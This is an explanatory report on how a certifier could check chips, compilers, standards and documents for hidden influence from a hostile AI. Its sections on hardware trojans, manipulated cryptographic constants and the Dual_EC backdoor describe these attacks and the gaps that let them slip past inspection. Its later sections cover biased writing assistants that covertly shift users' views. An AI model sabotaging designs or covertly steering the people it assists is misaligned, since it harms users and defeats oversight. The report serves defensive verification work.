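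Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell most of the world's chip-design software, all offered AI agents by September 2026. In June, Cadence announced a "fully autonomous virtual engineer" built with Nvidia's language models, according to Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026). In September, Synopsys introduced a platform with seven specialised agents, due for general release by the end of the year, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026). News followed a week later that Synopsys and OpenAI would build a model to operate chip-design programs. In *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, Uko (2026) expected the model to help engineers deliver more sophisticated chips faster.

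Chip design tool companies mean different things by "autonomous", but Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, writes that the new agents "all answer to older tools". This should help a certifier, because checks on the older tools' output don't depend on who or what operated the tools, as long as the agent doesn't also run the checks.

Tracking which AI models were used to design a chip may become harder. In October, Cadence announced its Maestro models for its chip-design agents, and customers can train these models further on their own designs (Downing, 2026, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*). Two chip companies that both list Maestro in their records may therefore have used models with different weights.

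### Equivalence checking

An equivalence checker is a program that tests whether two descriptions of a circuit always give the same results. Chip companies routinely use one to compare a netlist with the HDL text it came from, or a changed circuit with the original.

When the calculator adds two binary digits, a and b, the last digit of the sum is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Designers can build this in several ways, including:

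- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)
- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

Both circuits output 0 for the inputs 00 and 11, and 1 for 01 and 10. These are the only four possible inputs, so the circuits are equivalent. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

The checker avoids this by treating the question as a logic problem. It connects both circuits to the same inputs and adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever their outputs differ. A solver then looks for an input that makes this gate output 1. If it finds one, anyone can run both circuits on that input and see the difference. If it proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent. Processors also store values from one step to the next, so the checker usually matches the storage cells in the two descriptions and compares the logic between them.

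For a change like AlphaEvolve's, a check that the new circuit is equivalent to the old one is better evidence than a record of who made the change. If the old circuit was trustworthy and the checker is sound, the new one computes the same results, even if a hostile AI proposed it. The check doesn't cover power use or timing, so the new circuit could still leak information through a side channel.

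A check against the HDL text, like a reproducible build, can't detect an unwanted function that someone hid in the text itself. The certifier also has to trust the checker, which often comes from a company that sells synthesis programs as well. Many logic solvers can write out a proof that a small separate program can check.

With open design tools, outsiders can also repeat the steps and compare the resulting files. As with any reproducible build, they need the same tool versions and settings, including the random seed that the cell-placement program often starts from. The build instructions in *Fedora on Litex+RocketChip, Self-Hosting Demo* (Somlo, 2023) choose a new seed for each run.

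### Diverse double-compiling for chips

A synthesis program is a kind of compiler, so a certifier can use DDC to test the program's binary against its source code. The certifier can do the same for firmware and for microcode, the built-in instructions that control many processors.

Chips could also carry a trusting-trust attack, because engineers design new processors on computers that contain older ones. A corrupt processor might interfere with the design software and so corrupt the next processor. This seems much less likely than the software version, since it is hard for a circuit to recognise what a program is doing, and an attacker has easier ways to tamper with a chip. Wheeler argues that DDC can in principle detect such an attack. The certifier would use trusted tools on another machine, or on a simulated one, to work out what the chip should contain, and compare the result with the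 real chip.

The first of Wheeler's two obstacles is legal. Most complex chips include licensed designs, known as IP cores, whose owners often forbid the chip's designers and manufacturer to see what is inside. Factories may also adjust a layout without telling the designers what they changed. A certifier who can't obtain the complete design can't check the chip against it.

The other obstacle is the lack of a good test for whether two chips are the same. Comparing hashes shows whether two copies of a binary are identical. But two working chips of the same design always differ slightly, because manufacturing leaves small harmless defects. A test would have to ignore these differences without missing a deliberate one of similar size. A match would also cover only the chip the certifier examined, not others from the same batch.

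### Electron microscopes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the most thorough public test of such a comparison. The test used chips from four manufacturing generations, named 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres after the approximate size of their features. One team made ten changes to each chip, and another looked for them without knowing where they were.

Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers altered the design files because they couldn't alter finished chips. The comparison between chip and design file works the same way whichever one has changed. For each chip, four of the ten changes affected filler cells, which only occupy empty space, and the other six swapped one logic cell for another.

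The second team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, which destroyed the chip. They photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, lined up thousands of images with the layout, and used software to compare each cell with others of the same type.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
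| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Changes to filler cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Changes to logic cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. On the 28 nm chip, however, only 7 of the 367 flagged cells were real changes, so someone would have to inspect all 367. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms across the four chips, and at 28 nm a single speck can hide a whole row of cells.

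The three misses could have been due to poor images or to cells that really look alike. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to find out. Their improved method found all 40 changes. But in every generation they found cells with different functions that they could barely tell apart, if at all, and the 28 nm chip had the most. A sharper microscope alone may therefore not solve the problem. The result applies only to images of this kind, and the researchers note that more expensive techniques might distinguish some of these cells.

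Designers can prevent much of this by avoiding cells that look alike. The researchers expect this to take little extra space and slow the chip only slightly, but designers have to do it before manufacture. Other defences at the design stage have had mixed results. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, tried to protect 7 nm layouts against tampering while three experts attacked them. Even the highly optimised layouts kept some weaknesses.

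Both imaging studies assume that the design sent to the factory contained nothing harmful. If an AI had put something harmful into the layout, the factory would have reproduced it, and the chip would still have matched the layout.

### How many chips a certifier can sample

Because the microscope destroys the chip, a certifier can examine only a sample and has to use the rest on trust. If the factory altered every chip, one specimen would be enough, provided the method detects the change. If it altered a share f of them, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one altered chip is

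P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of ten has only about a 10% chance of including an altered one, and the certifier would have to destroy 299 chips to raise that chance to 95%. Sampling like this gives an election office little protection if someone alters only the few chips meant for that office.

Imaging is also slow. At the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need about five months to photograph a single layer of a 100 mm² chip, an ordinary size for a computer's main processor. More or faster microscopes would shorten this, but few buyers could afford to check hundreds of large chips this way.

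### X-rays

X-rays can image a chip's circuits without destroying them. In ptychographic X-ray laminography, researchers rotate the chip in an angled beam and calculate a three-dimensional image from how the X-rays scatter. Woo (2020), in *Three-Dimensional Chip Imaging*, reports that a Swiss and American team used this method on a chip made with 16 nm technology and could make out details as small as 18.9 nm. The team first had to remove some of the chip's silicon, polishing it down to a thickness of 20 micrometres (0.02 mm).

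It was also slow. After a 30-hour overview scan, the team needed 60 hours for a detailed image of a region 40 by 40 µm and 4 µm deep. At that rate, a square millimetre, which contains 625 such regions, would take more than four years. The researchers expected a brighter X-ray source to cover 300 by 300 µm in three hours, or a square millimetre in about 33 hours, but at a resolution of only 50 nm.

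In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) describe a related method that produces sharper images, showing details as small as 4 nm. They still consider such methods too slow for large-scale inspection and are working on ways to scan faster and reduce radiation damage.

These techniques need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, points out that someone could swap or alter the chip on the way there or back. A certifier would therefore have to carry it in person.

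### Infrared light

Huang's method, IRIS, lets users inspect a chip already installed in a finished product. Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of roughly 1,000 to 1,100 nm, which ordinary camera sensors can detect faintly. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, lit the back of the chip with infrared lamps and photographed the circuits through the silicon.

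This is cheap enough for individuals and doesn't harm the chip, so a laboratory could check every suitable computer it uses. It works only if the chip's package leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as many packages for phone chips do.

The images are much coarser than those from an electron microscope. Each pixel covers 1.1 to 1.9 µm, while a typical logic cell in a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 µm tall. A user can count the memory blocks and estimate their size to within a few rows or columns, but can't identify individual cells.

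Huang therefore proposes combining IRIS with self-tests, in which the chip checks its own logic. A self-test alone isn't enough, because an altered chip could contain extra circuitry that supplies the right answers. But the extra circuitry takes up space, and a well-designed test can force it to be large enough for IRIS to reveal. According to Huang's rough calculation, this shouldn't be difficult at 28 nm. The paper doesn't report a trial on an altered chip.

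| Method | Effect on the chip | Finest detail | How many chips | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | Destroys it | Parts of a logic cell | A sample | Changes between cells that look alike, and any change in the other chips |
| X-ray laminography | Requires thinning it | 18.9 nm | A few | Anything outside the small region scanned in detail |
| IRIS | None | 1 to 2 µm | Every chip with an exposed back | Changes to a few cells |

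Researchers have described alterations too small or subtle to detect with most of these methods, including ordinary electron microscopy. A clean image therefore rules out only the kinds of changes that the method can detect, and the certificate would have to list them.

### Chips that the user configures

Some developers avoid much of the inspection problem by using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a large grid of identical blocks and no particular function when it leaves the factory. The user loads a file called a bitstream, which sets what each block does and how the blocks connect. The FPGA then behaves like the processor described in the HDL text.

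Somlo (2019), in *A Trustworthy, Free (Libre), Linux Capable, Self-Hosting 64bit RISC-V Computer*, gives two reasons to trust an FPGA more than an ordinary processor. The manufacturer doesn't know what the buyer will use the chip for, or which block will hold the setting that separates trusted programs from untrusted ones. It could still make the chip stop working, but Somlo argues that it couldn't make the computer secretly act against its owner. An FPGA's regular grid of blocks is also easier to inspect under a microscope, since every block should look like its neighbours.

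The first reason is good but not conclusive. An FPGA has some fixed circuits, such as those that load the bitstream, and the factory knows where these are. The factory may also be able to guess the design if thousands of people load the same published bitstream.

Somlo wants a computer that can rebuild all of its own software and processor design. The plan starts on an ordinary PC, where the builder checks a C compiler with diverse double-compiling (DDC) and uses it to compile open-source hardware design tools. The builder then produces a Linux system and a bitstream that configures an FPGA board as an open processor called Rocket. Once the board starts up as a working computer, it recompiles everything from source, and from then on it needs no outside tools.

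By January 2023, a board with a 50 MHz processor and 512 MB of memory could run the Linux distribution Fedora. Somlo (2023) calls it the slowest computer still able to do so in *Self-Hosting (Almost) All The Way Down*. In the public demonstration, the recording of which lasts four hours and 45 minutes, the board installed the design tools and built a small bitstream that makes a light blink. It didn't rebuild the bitstream for the whole computer there, and it used a ready-made copy of Fedora, so the certifier would still have to trust whoever built that copy.

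Such a computer is too slow for some tasks. In Somlo's 2020 tests, a 60 MHz version scored 104 on CoreMark, a standard benchmark. A 133 MHz Pentium, a PC processor from the 1990s, scored 283, and a 2.4 GHz server processor scored 12,489. The FPGA computer could easily run the calculator, and perhaps count votes in a small election, but it could hardly run a large AI model.

Huang's Precursor, a handheld device for storing passwords and other secrets, is a product based on the same idea. Its main processor runs on an FPGA, and Huang chose a simple screen and keyboard that users can inspect themselves. Somlo's tools are all open source, but Precursor's developers build the bitstream with the FPGA maker's closed-source program, so nobody outside that company can review how the program translates the design.

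Even with open tools, the user has to trust the FPGA, the memory chips, the PC that produced the first bitstream and the people who reviewed the source code. Lattice introduced the FPGA family on Somlo's board in 2014, so its basic design is older than AI coding assistants. The open design tools are newer, and their developers still accept changes, so a certifier would have to find out whether an AI wrote any of their code.

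## Documents, standards and unexplained constants

Engineers who design processors and write compilers work from standards, manuals and specifications. Computers don't run these documents, but engineers copy the choices in them into hardware and software. For example, if a standard for computer arithmetic requires rounding halves to the nearest even number, a calculator that follows it will round 2.5 to 2, no matter who wrote its code.

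A bad choice in a standard can defeat methods that depend on independent work. Two companies may write their compilers separately, but if both follow the same flawed language standard, both compilers will have the flaw. A reviewer who compares the code with the standard will find nothing wrong. A company also can't easily depart from a standard, because its products might stop working with everyone else's.

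The best-documented cases come from cryptography, where standards contain long numbers that engineers have to copy exactly and few can evaluate.

### Seeds from the NSA

Suppose the calculator checks a digital signature before it installs an update. Many such checks use an elliptic curve called P-256. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda notes that P-256 and a larger relative, P-384, are behind the certificates that secure much of the web. The curve consists of the solutions to

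y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime number, b is a fixed number, and "mod p" means that only remainders after division by p count. A computer can easily multiply a point on the curve by a secret number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret number from the result. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains that nearly every b should be safe, as far as anyone knows. In principle, though, someone could have picked a b that weakens the encryption.

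The US standards agency NIST published P-256 and four similar elliptic curves in 2000, each with a 20-byte number called the seed. Anyone can put the seed through the hash function SHA-1 and use the result to check b, the constant in the curve's equation. Nobody knows how to run SHA-1 backwards, so the designer couldn't have picked b first and then worked out a seed to match.

The designer could still have tried many seeds and kept one that gave a weak curve. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, supplied the seeds and didn't explain them. As early as 1999, the cryptographer Michael Scott asked whether the agency wanted to be distrusted.

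Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, tested how much protection a hashed seed gives. In place of a real weakness, they used a harmless marker that only one curve in about four billion would have by chance. Within seven hours, using 41 graphics cards, they found a curve with the marker and a seed that passed the public check. A hashed seed therefore protects only against weaknesses too rare for the designer to find by searching. The standard curves that Chinese and French agencies published in 2010 and 2011 offer even less protection, because they came with no justification.

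### Nothing up my sleeve

Many designers try to avoid suspicion with a "nothing-up-my-sleeve number", a constant from a source they couldn't have influenced, such as the digits of π. The hash function SHA-1 uses the square roots of 2, 3, 5 and 10, and the older MD5 uses the sines of the whole numbers from 1 to 64. Brainpool, a German consortium whose members were sceptical of the NIST seeds, published curves in 2005 with seeds taken from the digits of e.

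But somebody still has to choose e over π and decide how to turn its digits into a curve. Bernstein and colleagues published a curve based on the cosine of 1, with a short procedure and a plausible reason for each step. The curve contained another harmless marker, which they had picked in advance and which appears by chance in about one curve in 130,000. They had found the curve by trying about a million procedures that all sounded equally natural.

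Choosing the smallest number that meets a list of requirements leaves less freedom, but still a lot, because someone has to choose the requirements. Plausible variations on one such proposal, from Microsoft researchers, gave hundreds of thousands of different curves.

A public procedure also helps only if somebody runs it. Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's and found that it didn't produce any of the consortium's published curves below 512 bits. A later Brainpool document had given a procedure that did, but they found no public mention of the discrepancy. The discrepancy appears to have been a mistake, since the two procedures were almost the same.

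### Measuring the freedom

If a designer chooses among N equally defensible options, the choice can carry up to log₂ N bits of the designer's intent. The calculator's programmer had two acceptable rounding rules, so that choice could carry one bit. This is an upper limit because the designer may have had no hidden intent.

Suppose a designer needs a hash function and a natural constant for a new curve. Bernstein and colleagues list at least ten standard hash functions that would raise no eyebrows, and they used 17 constants. That gives

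N = 10 × 17 = 170, and log₂ 170 ≈ 7.4 bits

Each further choice, such as the length of the input, multiplies N again. Bernstein and colleagues tried a million procedures, which amounts to about 20 bits, and they estimate that varying a few more features would have given more than 30 bits.

To see what those bits are worth, suppose that a fraction ε of all options has a weakness that only the designer knows about. As with a sample of chips, the chance that at least one of the N options has it is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is close to Nε as long as Nε is small. Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, make the same point and warn that N is surprisingly high. For a weakness that affects one option in a million, the chances are:

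| Choice | N | Bits | Chance that some option has the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding rule | 2 | 1 | 0.0002% |
| Hash function and constant | 170 | 7.4 | 0.017% |
| Full procedure for a curve | About 1 million | 20 | 65% |
| Full procedure, with more features varied | Over 1 billion | Over 30 | Almost 100% |

A good reason for the chosen option doesn't reduce N if the designer could have given an equally good reason for the others. Bernstein and colleagues found that people who see a single procedure have great difficulty imagining how many alternatives there were. If a language model helped draft the standard, it could easily have supplied a plausible reason for any of a million options, so the certifier would have to count the alternatives instead of judging the reason.

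Designers can reduce N by committing to a procedure before anyone can know its output. In 2015 Baignères and colleagues proposed generating a curve this way, from future lottery draws.

### The clock readings

For years the only account of the NIST seeds came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had generated them. In 2014 he told Bernstein by email that he remembered hashing a joke message, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but not the exact words or procedure. He died in early 2023. That October, Valsorda announced a bounty for finding the seeds' origin, and searchers tried joke phrases without success.

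Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced the answer on 16 October 2026. Owen's *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (2026) summarises how an internal version of Claude found it. The model guessed that the NSA's program had used an ordinary random number generator from a 1990s programming library. Some seeds from a related family of curves had a pattern that supported this guess and would occur by chance only once in 5,810 cases.

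Such a generator always gives the same output from the same starting number, and programmers often start it from the computer's clock. All ten seeds for curves of P-256's type, five from NIST and five from another standard, came from a generator started with clock readings between May 1997 and April 1998. For P-256, the clock reading was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd the program tried.

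Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with a separately written program and awarded the bounty. Anyone can check the result without trusting Claude or Anthropic by starting the generator from the same time and comparing its output with the published seed.

The finding greatly reduces the freedom the NSA could have had. Valsorda generously assumes that the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 usable seeds after it. That gives 63 million × 16, or about a billion options, which is just under 30 bits. The most worrying published scenario, which Bernstein and Lange described in 2017, needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many options. Valsorda concludes that the finding completely rules out that scenario.

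Thirty bits would still be enough to find a curve with a weakness that affects one curve in a million. But cryptographers have studied these curves for more than 25 years without finding a weakness that common. The search would also have taken a great deal of computation, since testing whether a single seed gave a usable curve was a state-of-the-art calculation in 1997.

The program skipped about half of the usable seeds, including number 876 in P-256's run. Nobody knows why, though a bug is one possibility. Owen adds that the origins of one seed from the related family and of most of the curves' base points, which are another set of constants in the standard, are still unknown.

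The mistaken joke phrase may be the most useful part of the story for a certifier, because a signed statement from Solinas would have been false even though he did the work himself and apparently answered in good faith. The true origin of the seeds came to light only because the generator was weak enough that its output could be traced back to its starting point. With a better generator, innocent seeds might never have been explained. The NSA would have prevented the dispute if it had kept a note of the time and a copy of the program in 1997.

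### Dual_EC_DRBG

Another NIST standard had given people good reason to suspect the NSA. In June 2006, NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm that stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long series of random-looking numbers, which programs use for purposes such as making secret keys.

The algorithm uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Anyone who knows the secret number that connects them can predict all later outputs from a single output. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) compares this number to a skeleton key. The simplest way to make Q is to multiply P by a random number, and whoever does so knows the secret number.

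The designer of a weak curve has to search for a rare b, but every possible Q has a secret number that works as a skeleton key. The danger with Q therefore depends on whether the designer knows that number, and counting the designer's options doesn't help to assess it. The remedy would have been to derive Q from a public source in a way that left nobody knowing the number.

In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public key for a random private key. He added that an explainable Q had been possible, but the NSA had blocked the idea and he was "not allowed to publicly discuss it".

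The authorship record would have misled a certifier. The standard listed two authors, Kelsey and Elaine Barker, both from NIST. As far as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen know, no document published at the time identified the NSA as the algorithm's source, although Kelsey later said publicly that it was. Kelsey had also relied on the NSA to review its own work, asking in an internal draft for "one of the NSA guys" to check the passage on the algorithm's security and noting "here's the limit of my competence".

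In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible backdoor. NIST kept the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number. In September 2013, newspapers reported on classified memos that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Bernstein and Lange cite the same reports as describing a $250 million a year NSA programme whose aims included influencing commercial cryptography standards.

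By then dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual_EC_DRBG. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make it the default in one of them. NIST (2013) advised users to stop using the algorithm, and NIST (2015) announced its removal from the recommendations, nine years after it became a standard. The affair also led NIST to review how it develops cryptographic standards.

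In 2007 both the curve seeds and the point Q were unexplained numbers from the NSA. The seeds now appear to have been harmless and Q almost certainly wasn't, but a certifier couldn't have told them apart by their missing explanations. Rejecting every unexplained constant would have been safer, even though it would have meant rejecting some harmless ones.

### Evidence of who wrote a text

Most of a standard or manual is prose, which, unlike some constants, nobody can regenerate from a seed such as a clock reading. A certifier checking whether an AI wrote the prose has much the same kinds of evidence as for code: signed records, watermarks, detectors and the author's word.

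Content Credentials are signed records attached to a file. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Each record contains a hash of the content and can list the steps used to make and edit it, including any use of AI. The signer can leave something out, as with a signed build record. Credentials were designed mainly for images and video. A PDF can carry them, but they are easily lost when someone copies its text into another document. The absence of credentials therefore doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote a manual.

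Text watermarks work like those for code. Google cautions that its own, SynthID, works less well on factual answers, because they allow less choice of words, and that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly weaken it. Technical standards are hard to watermark because they repeat exact terms rather than vary the wording.

Detectors of AI-written prose are now much better than detectors of AI-written code. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The best, Pangram, had rates of false alarms and missed AI text close to zero, and it was the only one that could keep false alarms to 0.5% without missing much more AI text. The test used ordinary material such as news, reviews and résumés, so the error rates may differ for standards. People who often use AI for writing can also detect it well. In a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, the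 majority verdict of five such people was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

Even a perfect detector of AI writing would analyze only a document's wording. If an engineer asks an AI which constant to use and then writes the paragraph by hand, the detector should correctly report human writing. That document is more dangerous, if the AI is hostile, than one in which an engineer made every technical decision and had an AI polish the English, which the detector may report as AI writing. A 20-byte seed contains no prose for a detector to analyze.

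"Human-authored" certificates rely mostly on promises. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced one for books in January 2025. The author signs an agreement that a person wrote the text, apart from minor uses of AI such as spelling and grammar checks. Books By People, a British scheme, certifies publishers and asks about their editorial practices. Some writing tools can record which passages the author typed and which they pasted, but an author can also type out an AI's answer. None of these certificates covers advice that an AI gave before the author began to write.

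### How much technical text AI writes

The best estimates of AI use in writing documents are for research papers. Liang and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.1 million papers and preprints published up to September 2024. They estimated that language models had written or modified up to 22% of the text in computer science and up to 9% in mathematics. Kobak and colleagues (2025) counted words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after chatbots appeared. They concluded that AI had helped to write at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

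Both methods estimate a share for a whole collection and can't identify individual papers. In November 2025, Pangram's makers classified individual papers and peer reviews from ICLR, a large AI conference, and judged 21% of the reviews but only about 1% of the papers to be entirely AI-generated. The difference matters for standards too, because their quality depends on reviewers' comments as well as on the text.

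These figures are one to two years old, and the current shares are probably higher. They don't cover standards or processor manuals. A certifier would have to ask the publishers of those documents for figures.

Documents written before capable AI, like software from that time, raise no question of AI influence. The NIST curves date from the 1990s, so no language model had any part in them. However, Valsorda points out that they have been cleared of suspicion just as new signature methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, are about to replace them. NIST published the first standards for those methods in August 2024. Researchers had submitted the underlying designs in 2017, before capable AI, but NIST completed the final text after chatbots had come into wide use. A certifier with an early cut-off date could accept the 2017 designs but would need separate evidence about every later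 change.

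## Indirect influence on human designers

If an engineer asks an AI for advice and then writes the code or standard by hand, there is no AI-written text for a detector to find. Researchers can still measure this influence by giving AI suggestions to some people but not others and comparing the groups. Most of these experiments are about opinions, and fewer are about programming.

### Writing assistants that take sides

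In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 and suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

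Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the others to argue its side in their sentences. Most of them hadn't simply let it write the post. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without it and took only 11.5% whole from its suggestions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

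Psychologists often express such a difference as an effect size,

d = (average with the assistant − average without it) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. Here d was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, which is small by the usual standards. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.22 means that a random person from the assisted group leans further towards the assistant's side than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

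Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. People's writing also leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas good arguments would probably have persuaded them gradually. Jakesch and colleagues therefore think the influence was at least partly subconscious. They deliberately used a strong bias and a topic on which few people have fixed views, so an ordinary assistant may have less effect.

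Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two further experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests. An assistant that favoured the tests moved its users' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read a list of the same arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less. About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, but their opinions moved too.

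In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers told some of them beforehand, and others straight afterwards, that the assistant was biased, but neither step reduced the shift. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

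This is a problem for a company that lets its engineers consult an untrusted AI provided they know it is untrusted. But the experiments measured only short-term effects, and Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared beside the suggestions.

An assistant can also have a slant that nobody intended. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that even a supposedly neutral assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to offer. AI help may also affect people who never use it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how readers see people who write with AI, in five studies covering 2,939 writers. Members of a standards committee could misjudge a colleague's position because an AI had reworded the colleague's comments, even if the colleague's opinion hadn't changed.

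### Words that people pick up from chatbots

People also carry an AI's habits into work they do without it. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of several objects or features, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", assigned at random for each player. The players then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 players (3%) had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

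The researchers also looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation. They focused on words that ChatGPT used far more than people did, such as "delve". To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" occurred in about 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated, with a wide margin of error (22% to 63%).

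The effect on "delve" later reversed, and by early 2026 the word was about 15% below its expected level in those podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models also used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, stayed above their expected levels.

These results show that people can pick up an AI's preferences, such as "mug" over "cup", without noticing and keep them after the conversation ends. That word choice would not make a calculator's design any worse, and the results don't show that technical judgements spread in the same way. The podcast figures are averages, and nobody could tell from a recording whether a particular speaker said "delve" because of ChatGPT or because they had heard it on another podcast.

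### Security choices with AI help

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which 47 programmers, mostly students, attempted five security-related tasks. The 33 who had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex wrote secure solutions less often on four of the tasks than the 14 who worked without it. On a database task, 36% of those with the assistant left a flaw that would let a user's input run as a command, compared with 7% of those without. On average, the people with AI help were still more confident that their answers were secure. The sample was small, and the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for experience and training.

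One of the tasks was to write code that signs a message. Only 3% of the people with the assistant produced a secure solution, compared with 21% of those without it. The most common mistake, a poor source of randomness, came directly from the library that the assistant had picked. Some of the libraries it used were labelled insecure in their own documentation. The choice of library is a design decision that can remain even after a programmer rewrites every line of the AI's code by hand.

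Newer trials have found no clear harm. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub's Copilot and one without. On the harder task, 91% of developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 45% without it. No solution in either group was fully secure, and Copilot made no significant difference to security. The participants knew that the researchers would check security, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. They rarely recognised that their solutions were insecure.

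When Mousavi and colleagues later asked Copilot to review the code against good security practice, it corrected 13 of the 14 cases in which the code used an outdated encryption standard or left the version open. So some of the flaws had remained because nobody had asked Copilot to check for them.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 159 developers. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. Their average security scores were 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5, respectively, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Among the working programs, 40% of those written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19% of those written with Gemini. An assistant can presumably spread good advice as easily as bad advice.

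All these trials used ordinary assistants, not ones designed to do harm. Jost and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Oh and others with 30 professionals, where those using a deliberately corrupted coding tool were more likely to write insecure code. That experiment is closer to a certifier's problem, but it was small.

None of the trials separated the effect of an AI's advice from the effect of its code. Perry and colleagues used copying as a measure of trust in the assistant, but acknowledge that this misses cases where the AI influenced an answer without the participant copying anything.

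### How far the opinion results apply to engineering

An AI can sway non-political judgements. In an experiment described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people looked at 12 faces and decided whether they were more sad or more happy overall. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the cases where it agreed.

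But most engineering decisions are checked against more than the designer's own opinion. If an AI persuaded the calculator's programmer that 2 + 2 is 5, the first test would expose the mistake. Colleagues may object to a bad design, and engineers can look things up. *Exploring Individual Factors in the Adoption of LLMs* (2025) suggests that engineers with plenty of other support for their decisions may rely less on an AI's recommendations, though this is only a plausible explanation of its results. In Jost and colleagues' trial, developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, and several said they checked Gemini's output against what they already knew.

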